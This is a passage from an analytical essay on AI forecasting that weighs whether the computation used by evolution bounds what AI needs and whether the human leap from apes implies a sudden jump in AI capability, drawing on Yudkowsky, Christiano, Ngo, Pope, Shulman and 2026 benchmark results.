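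The simulation argument loosens this limit, because SIA then mainly requires enough civilisations to claim most of the resources for computing. If one civilisation per galaxy were enough to do that, k might be as high as about 11.

Under SSA with a reference class of civilisations, our existence puts no limit on k, so any limit has to come from the evolutionary record. It helps to divide the history into three stretches. The chances of getting through them multiply, so the exponents add:

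k = k(before nervous systems) + k(from there to crow-level intelligence) + k(from there to humans)

Convergent evolution makes the middle term small, apart from any luck that octopuses and crows shared with us.

The term for the time before nervous systems could be enormous without adding to the computation needed by an engineer, who can start with simulated neurons and doesn't have to wait for life to begin or complex cells to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom raise two possible exceptions. They cite Eric Baum's argument that the organisation of genomes, which evolved before nervous systems, is itself a valuable aid to an evolutionary search. They also suggest that early neurons might have had some subtle but essential feature that current models omit, in which case every rerun might fail until someone discovered it.

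That leaves the stretch from crow-level intelligence to ours. The hard-steps model allows at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but it doesn't limit how hard that step could be. Schulman's point doesn't help with a single step, because running evolution ten times as long makes success only about ten times as likely.

Engineers could still avoid much of the computation by keeping a copy once they had evolved something like an ape's brain, then rerunning only what came next. The last six million years lasted about 2 × 10^14 seconds. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at a time, each with a brain doing a generous 10^15 operations per second, rerunning that stretch would take about 2 × 10^34 operations. Engineers could do that five million times with another 10^41 operations. A step with odds of one in a million would barely raise the ceiling, but much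 longer odds would raise it in proportion.

Erdil thought a correction might be unnecessary. He argued that everything relevant to general intelligence appeared in the last few million years, which is far less time than a hard step typically takes. This is a good argument if the wait for the last step began only once there were apes, but it may have begun tens of millions of years earlier, with the first clever animals.

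### The ceiling and the training runs of 2026

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026, which probably include Anthropic's Mythos 5. The table shows how long all animal brains together would take to perform as many operations, at Cotra's rate of 10^25 per second. The data centre in the fourth row is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

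| Computation | Operations | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II (2019) | 10^23 | a hundredth of a second |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | about 2 minutes |
| Largest known data centre, at full speed for a year | 2 × 10^28 | about 40 minutes |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | the whole period |

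The largest models of 2026 can do many kinds of expert work, and training one took about a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's ceiling. This comparison favors the engineers, because evolution's total includes all its failures, while the figure for a single training run leaves out the engineers' earlier failures. But even if all AI research to date had used 10,000 times as much computation as the largest run, the total would still be about ten orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

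One reason for the difference is that the usual training method searches far more efficiently than natural selection. After each batch of examples, it computes which way to adjust every parameter in the model, whereas selection only favours the animals that leave more offspring. Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to cut the weight of the evolution anchor in Cotra's forecast from 10 per cent to 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. The models also learned from human writing, which evolution did not have.

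All of this is consistent with the ceiling, which allows any lower amount of computation, but it shows how little the ceiling could help a forecaster. Suppose that in 2020, when the largest runs used about 10^23 operations, a forecaster had thought the amount needed for highly capable AI was equally likely to have any order of magnitude from there up to 10^41. The forecaster would have given a 22 per cent chance that 10^27 operations would be enough. Raising the upper limit by 20 orders of magnitude to allow for evolution's luck lowers that chance to 11 per cent, and raising it by 1,000 lowers it to 0.4 per cent. The correction for selection effects therefore makes a large difference to the forecast, but even without it the ceiling allows success at almost any point over 18 orders of magnitude.

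The ceiling had little influence on Cotra's own forecast. She gave a 10 per cent probability that even evolution's computation would not be enough, and said that 25 per cent would be defensible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander examined why her median date for transformative AI, in the 2050s, now seems too late. He found that removing the most extreme anchors would barely have changed that date. Cotra had expected effective computing power, which includes improvements in algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed.

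One commenter on Erdil's post thought that any theory based on evolution's computation was discredited because it failed to explain the success of deep learning. Erdil answered that evolution's computation was only an upper bound, and that progress up to then was not strong evidence against a requirement of around 10^40 operations. By 2026 that requirement looked much less plausible for most intellectual work, though AI models still failed at some visual tasks that people find easy.

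Someone who expects current methods to stall before they match people at everything could still fall back on rerunning evolution. At about $2 an hour for a chip doing 10^15 operations per second, the 10^41 operations would cost roughly 500 million times the world's annual output. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years, but much of the growth has come from higher spending, which could not keep rising for nearly that long.

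## Whether the human leap is evidence that AI will leap

Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this gap as evidence about what kinds of mind are possible. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added many since the two lineages split. If those few changes brought so many new abilities, he argued, there must be places in the space of possible designs where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability". He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' brain technology but less than 10 per cent of humans' impact on the environment.

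If AI is like this, a system could have nearly every part of a very capable one and still achieve little until its developers added the last part. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, the chain reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows. An hour before the first reactor worked, its builders had nearly all of it in place, but it produced almost no power.

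The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky more about whether change will be discontinuous than about whether it will be fast. Christiano also expects AI to transform the economy quickly, but predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky does not expect the slower doubling to come first as a warning.

### How far one case can move a forecast

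Suppose someone who has not yet considered human evolution gives a large discontinuity in AI a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the human leap is twice as probable with a threshold in minds that AI must also cross as without one, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. If it is five times as probable, they become 5 to 9, or 36 per cent.

The ratio depends mainly on how probable such a leap would have been without the threshold. Christiano noted that the prior probability of his own explanation limits how much the human case can teach us about intelligence. If a threshold would certainly have produced a leap like ours, and other causes would have produced one with probability r, then

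likelihood ratio = 1 / r

| Chance of a leap like ours without the threshold (r) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an AI discontinuity, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 12% |

These figures are generous to Yudkowsky's argument because they assume that a threshold in evolution would guarantee a discontinuity in AI. Yudkowsky replied that theories built to explain away a few contradictory facts often aren't very probable to begin with. That is a good reason not to give r a high value just because someone can tell a story. But part of r comes from how people chose the example, and that part doesn't depend on any particular story about apes.

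### A case chosen after the fact

Humans study their own lineage because it produced people who could study it, and if elephants had leapt ahead instead, they would be studying theirs. Suppose that half of all clever lineages would leap ahead if minds have a threshold, and a tenth would do so otherwise. For a lineage picked in advance, a leap would favour the threshold by 5 to 1. But if there were ten such lineages and the first to leap supplied the observers, the relevant chance is that at least one would leap. That chance is 99.9 per cent with a threshold and 65 per cent without one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. This assumes that slow climbers would also have produced observers eventually. If only leaping lineages produce observers, every observer finds a leap in its past and the ratio is 1.

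Looking at other species is one way to escape this problem. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than lions and leopards but do not dominate them, and that the big cats sometimes kill them. Its author, who admits to being no expert, knew of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it. If there isn't one, a little more intelligence does not usually bring much more power. The comparison doesn't rule out a single threshold that only our ancestors crossed, but that would be much less worrying for AI, because systems that have learned language and science from people might already have crossed it, and the human case gives no reason to expect another one higher up.

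People also chose what to measure after they knew the result. Moon landings and power stations show the largest possible difference between humans and apes, while brain size differs less than fourfold. One reader of the post, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, noted that chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and react faster in some complex tasks. Even human power over the environment came late. *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so nearly all the dramatic effects fall in the last 4 per cent of our species' history, long after brains had reached their present size. Another reader replied that hunter-gatherers already depended on complicated techniques for preparing food, which they had to learn from each other. That makes the difference from chimpanzees older, but also more gradual.

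Large projects exaggerate differences in ability because so many things have to go right. If a project has 20 steps and someone completes each with probability q, the chance of finishing it is

q^20

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, each with probability q, the chance of completing it is about one in a million when q is 0.5 and 12 per cent when q is 0.9. Improving each step by less than a factor of two makes success more than 100,000 times as likely, without any threshold in the underlying ability. A Moon landing has far more than 20 steps, so a species well below our level might have achieved none of it.

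The gap between humans and other primates looks larger because the species in between are extinct. In a debate, Yudkowsky asked where to find the primate that can drive a car with only ten times the accident rate of a human driver. *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about two and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, might have been a candidate, but we can't test its abilities. Yudkowsky called it "a slightly worse human" in the same debate, which is the kind of intermediate he argued was missing.

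### Why a hard step looks like a leap

The hard-steps model allows at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there was one, the change could look abrupt even if small gains in intelligence usually bring only small gains in ability. Suppose that clever animals had to wait 50 million years for one rare mutation, which gave its carriers a breeding advantage of 1 per cent. On Carter's estimate, selection could spread it in a few thousand generations, or roughly 75,000 years in a species like ours. Looking back, we would see a long period in which nothing happened, followed by a change that took less than 0.2 per cent of that time. The contrast would result from the mutation's rarity. It wouldn't show that slightly more memory or neurons make a mind far more capable.

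If we reason as Carter did, an explanation that needs a freak accident doesn't deserve the very low probability we would normally give it, because observers exist only where the accident happened. A hard step can therefore contribute more to r than its odds on a typical planet would suggest.

A hard step could still undermine forecasts of smooth progress in AI. If researchers lacked some essential ingredient, they might stall for years and then advance suddenly when they found it. But they may have already copied the ingredient, without knowing what it was, by training machines on human writing.

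### What each explanation predicts

There are several ways to explain why humans pulled away from other apes, and they have different consequences for AI.

| Explanation | Why the change was fast | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection changed | evolution had not been rewarding the abilities that make humans powerful | steady progress on whatever developers reward, with possible jumps elsewhere |
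| Knowledge began to accumulate | people stopped losing most of what they learned when they died | no repeat of the human leap, unless AI opens a new feedback loop |
| Larger brains began to pay | language and tools made learning more valuable | steady gains from larger models and more training |
| A rare change occurred | a long search ended | a stall if the ingredient is missing, and otherwise no special jump |
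| General ability has a threshold | a small change in design opened many fields at once | modest usefulness, then a sudden jump |

The first four explanations can all be partly true, even if there was a threshold. But each makes a fast human transition less surprising without one.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's explanation, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, because their success depends on other things. There could therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating knowledge, but that evolution didn't favor. Evolution doesn't select traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even when the whole group would benefit. Once circumstances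 began to favor the right skills, those skills could improve very quickly.

Developers have always wanted useful machines, so Christiano expects them to find simple, valuable changes early, while the rest of the system is still weak. He therefore expects the first AI with some general ability to be mediocre. AI Impacts similarly concludes that selecting for human-like success should make it possible to build agents that have brains the size of a chimpanzee's and resemble humans but are somewhat less capable.

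Yudkowsky considered this an argument from ignorance. In his view, the different aims of evolution and engineering don't tell us what path engineering will take, and Christiano had simply assumed that progress is smooth. The human case still shows that widely general designs exist close to much narrower ones. This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI can't leap, but it is weaker evidence that AI will, because developers looking for such a design might find it early, even though evolution overlooked it for millions of years.

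Ngo broke Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and he put the probability of a yes at 50 per cent. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and he put that at 30 per cent. If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15 per cent. However, Ngo found the questions very hard to make precise, and writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast change. The second question is also stricter than Christiano's argument requires. Developers don't need to find every simple improvement, as long as they keep judging their systems by how useful they are.

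To answer the first question, Ngo considered why chimpanzees have so little culture:

- He gave 40 per cent to the possibility that advanced cultural skills are not much use without human-level abilities of other kinds.
- He gave 45 per cent to the possibility that evolution doesn't directly select for them in such animals, as Christiano's argument requires.
- He gave 15 per cent to the possibility that they are too complex for such animals to acquire.

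Either the first or the third would suggest that AI might also improve suddenly once it had the necessary supporting skills. The most helpful experiment would be to breed chimpanzees for cultural learning. If a few thousand years of breeding produced apes that taught each other and improved their tools, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view. Ngo thought this fairly plausible, but he was puzzled that chimpanzees had evolved various kinds of altruism but not culture, since both could have started among relatives.

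He also doubted that people are so much better than evolution at noticing what they are missing. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers of modern AI systems choose a training task and let an automatic process work out the details. They often pick tasks that are easy to score and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other tasks. An ability that nobody was measuring could then appear suddenly, much as science did in a species that evolution had selected for other things. This seems the best reason to think that Christiano's explanation allows some surprises, though more in neglected abilities than in overall usefulness.

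### Knowledge that outlives its owner

Pope attributes the human leap mainly to culture. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information forward. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Humans could therefore leap ahead by passing on some of what they learned, without a sudden improvement in the individual brain.

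Psychologists have some direct evidence for this. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from others. The researchers' cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that special skills for social learning come first and let people build the rest of their abilities. But two-year-olds' brains still have a lot of developing to do, so the experiment can't show that culture alone explains what adults can do.

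Small improvements in copying can make a large difference. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on chains of people who pass on a skill. If each person copies it correctly with probability p, the average length of a chain is

1 / (1 − p)

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the length from 10 to 20. The effect is far greater if knowledge also leads to more knowledge. Suppose that every ten skills inspire an average of 0.8 new ones in each generation. The number of skills a group has is then multiplied each generation by

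p + 0.08

With p at 0.90, this is 0.98, and after 200 generations the group has lost 98 per cent of what it knew. With p at 0.95, it is 1.03, and after 200 generations the group knows about 370 times as much as when it began, even though its members would be hard to tell apart from those of the first group.

This works like Yudkowsky's reactor, with skills in place of atoms. The cultural explanation therefore keeps the threshold in human history but places it in the group rather than the individual mind. Whether AI could leap in the same way depends on whether it has a similar loss of knowledge that could be fixed.

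Pope thinks the human leap is not evidence that AI will leap. Language models learn from the accumulated human record from the start, and developers put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of letting millions of small ones learn and then deleting them. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old training would not help enormously. Pope sees no untapped gain for AI comparable to the billionfold difference that culture unlocked for humans.

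There are two good replies. The first is that chimpanzees raised in human homes showed that culture cannot be the whole explanation, so some change in the brain must have come first. That change might have been large or small, and we can't tell which from the speed of cultural growth. The second is that AI systems may still waste some of what they learn. An agent can spend hours working out how to do a task, then lose most of what it learned when the task ends. If developers found a cheap way to keep such lessons and share them among millions of copies, progress could speed up, though the saving would probably be much smaller than the one Pope calculates for humans.

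Pope accepts that AI progress could accelerate quickly in other ways. AI systems might do more AI research than people, or gather the data they need for new skills themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture. Neither prediction depends on evidence about apes, and researchers can test both by watching what AI systems do.

### A bigger brain or a better one

Carl Shulman reads primate evolution differently in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He draws on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. Humans also have an unusually long childhood. Shulman says that, in AI terms, we are a larger model with more training.

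Most animals die too young to benefit from a long childhood of learning. If half of a small animal's surviving young die every three months, only about 1 in 1,000 will live through a childhood of 30 months, so a brain that needs 30 months of learning is nearly worthless to it. Shulman thinks that language and technology made long learning worthwhile for our ancestors, through the same runaway growth of knowledge and brains that the cultural brain hypothesis describes. Other primates sometimes copy a useful trick, but they rarely teach it, so they easily lose it. Even humans can lose skills, as the small, isolated population of Tasmania did with some of its fishing techniques.

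On this account, AI should improve steadily as developers pay for larger models and longer training. Doubling the training roughly doubles its cost, but developers don't face an animal's risk of being killed before it finishes learning. Shulman does expect AI progress to become extremely fast once AI does much of the research, but he bases that on the feedback between research and computing power.

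In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky had objected to explanations based on brain size. He argued that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an australopith's brain fourfold were enough to make a human, evolution should have done it much sooner. He concluded that most of the difference lies in how the brain works. One answer, suggested by Shulman's account, is that a larger brain wasn't a net advantage until there was enough worth learning. These possibilities are hard to distinguish using the fossil record, which preserves the size of a brain but not its wiring.

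Both men think that improvements in brain design favoured growth in brain size, and vice versa. Yudkowsky points out that when a brain becomes more efficient, evolution can either shrink it to save energy or keep it large so that it can do more thinking. Hominid brains grew, and ours now uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. He sees no sign that each improvement took evolution longer than the one before. But he also says we can infer very little from this about how large the returns were.

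Differences among living people suggest that brain size alone increases cognitive ability only modestly. Shulman cites brain scans that show a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between the two. By his rough calculation, doubling the brain would raise ability by about two standard deviations, enough to take an average person into the top few per cent. That would be a large gain, but far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer. The estimate may be too high or too low, because childhood nutrition could affect both brain size and ability, and nobody has a brain twice the normal size.

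Together, these explanations and the choice of example make a leap like ours fairly probable even without a threshold that AI would also have to cross. If that probability is two-thirds, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the 10 per cent forecast rises to 14 per cent. Someone who finds the rival explanations contrived could defend a ratio of 2 or perhaps 3. To defend 5, they would have to put the probability of a leap without such a threshold at only 20 per cent, even after allowing for all the rival explanations, including a hard step and the effects of choosing the case and the measure afterwards.

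### Other technologies as a guide

The starting figure of 10 per cent was only an example, and a better one could be based on how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In 2007, for instance, the best chess program made slightly more than five years' worth of progress at once. The group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years across all technologies, though it knew of several other likely ones and had not finished looking. It concluded that the base rate is extremely low and that no argument it had seen justified a much higher figure for AI.

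This is useful evidence that large jumps are unusual, but to turn the count of five into a probability, we would need to know how many technologies and measures the researchers examined, and which of them resembled AI. A technology should also be more likely to make a large jump at some point in its development than in any single year.

AI Impacts leaves out cases where a measure goes from zero to something, since every invention does that. The first roller coaster, for example, took the number of roller coasters from zero to one. Someone who expects human-level AI to be the first of its kind might object that this excludes the most relevant cases. AI Impacts replies that if a new invention matters, it should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This seems right for most inventions, but it wouldn't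 reassure Yudkowsky, who expects the economy to stay on trend until an AI suddenly outpaces it.

Ngo objects more specifically that AI depends directly on computing power, which has been getting exponentially cheaper, so a better comparison would be with fields that depend on something similar, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing. If more computing can replace good ideas, its steady growth will smooth out the gaps between them. But if it makes good ideas more valuable, an idea that arrives late will bring a larger jump, because more computing power will be available to use it. Ngo suspected that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second.

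Yudkowsky distrusts this method when the new thing differs greatly from the old ones, because people choose different comparisons and get different answers. Ray Kurzweil compared the arrival of advanced AI to the steady improvement of computer chips. Robin Hanson compared it to four earlier changes in the rate of growth, which he dated to the first animal brains, the first humans, farming and industry. He predicted an economy that doubles every week to month. An online commenter grouped it with beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the human leap, which is a comparison with a single case. AI Impacts at least looked at technologies that people were deliberately trying to improve.

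### What AI's own progress shows

Since AI already exists, forecasters can compare these predictions with its record. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

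That is very fast, but a discontinuity is a departure from a trend, and a trend can itself be fast. Two results can't show whether progress between them was smooth. Anthropic's table helps a little, as it also lists scores of about 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If 21 per cent was the best score just before the new model, scores had risen by 18.5 percentage points in about a year, and the new model added another 20.3, or about 14 months of progress at the earlier rate. If we use the odds of success instead, which is often more sensible for scores that start near zero, the new model was about five months ahead. Either could count as a jump of some kind, but both are far short of ten years.

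A smooth improvement in reliability could produce the whole rise. If every project had 20 steps, an agent could produce it by improving from about 83 per cent of steps completed correctly to about 96 per cent. Real projects vary, and steps are not independent, but the calculation shows why a score can climb steeply while the underlying ability improves gradually.

Pope gives some more direct evidence that scaling up AI has predictable effects, quoting OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. It couldn't predict everything, and an ability that nobody thought to forecast could still have appeared suddenly.

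The intermediate scores may be more informative than the speed. An agent that can do a fifth or two-fifths of a set of paid projects is roughly what Christiano expected and what Yudkowsky said had no counterpart among apes. Suppose such a stage had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if AI progress is continuous and a 40 per cent chance if a large discontinuity is coming. Seeing it would favour continuous progress by 2.25 to 1, more than cancelling the 1.5 to 1 from the human leap. Together, the two pieces of evidence would lower the original 10 per cent probability of a discontinuity to about 7 per cent.

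The 40 per cent allows for Yudkowsky's suggestion in 2021 that the usual way of training neural networks might follow a more gradual path than evolution did, by learning very many shallow patterns, and that researchers could still find a deeper kind of generality later. A year of results on freelance projects can't rule out such a discovery. But any reason to expect it would have to come from how AI systems work, because the history of apes and humans is too weak to support it on its own.
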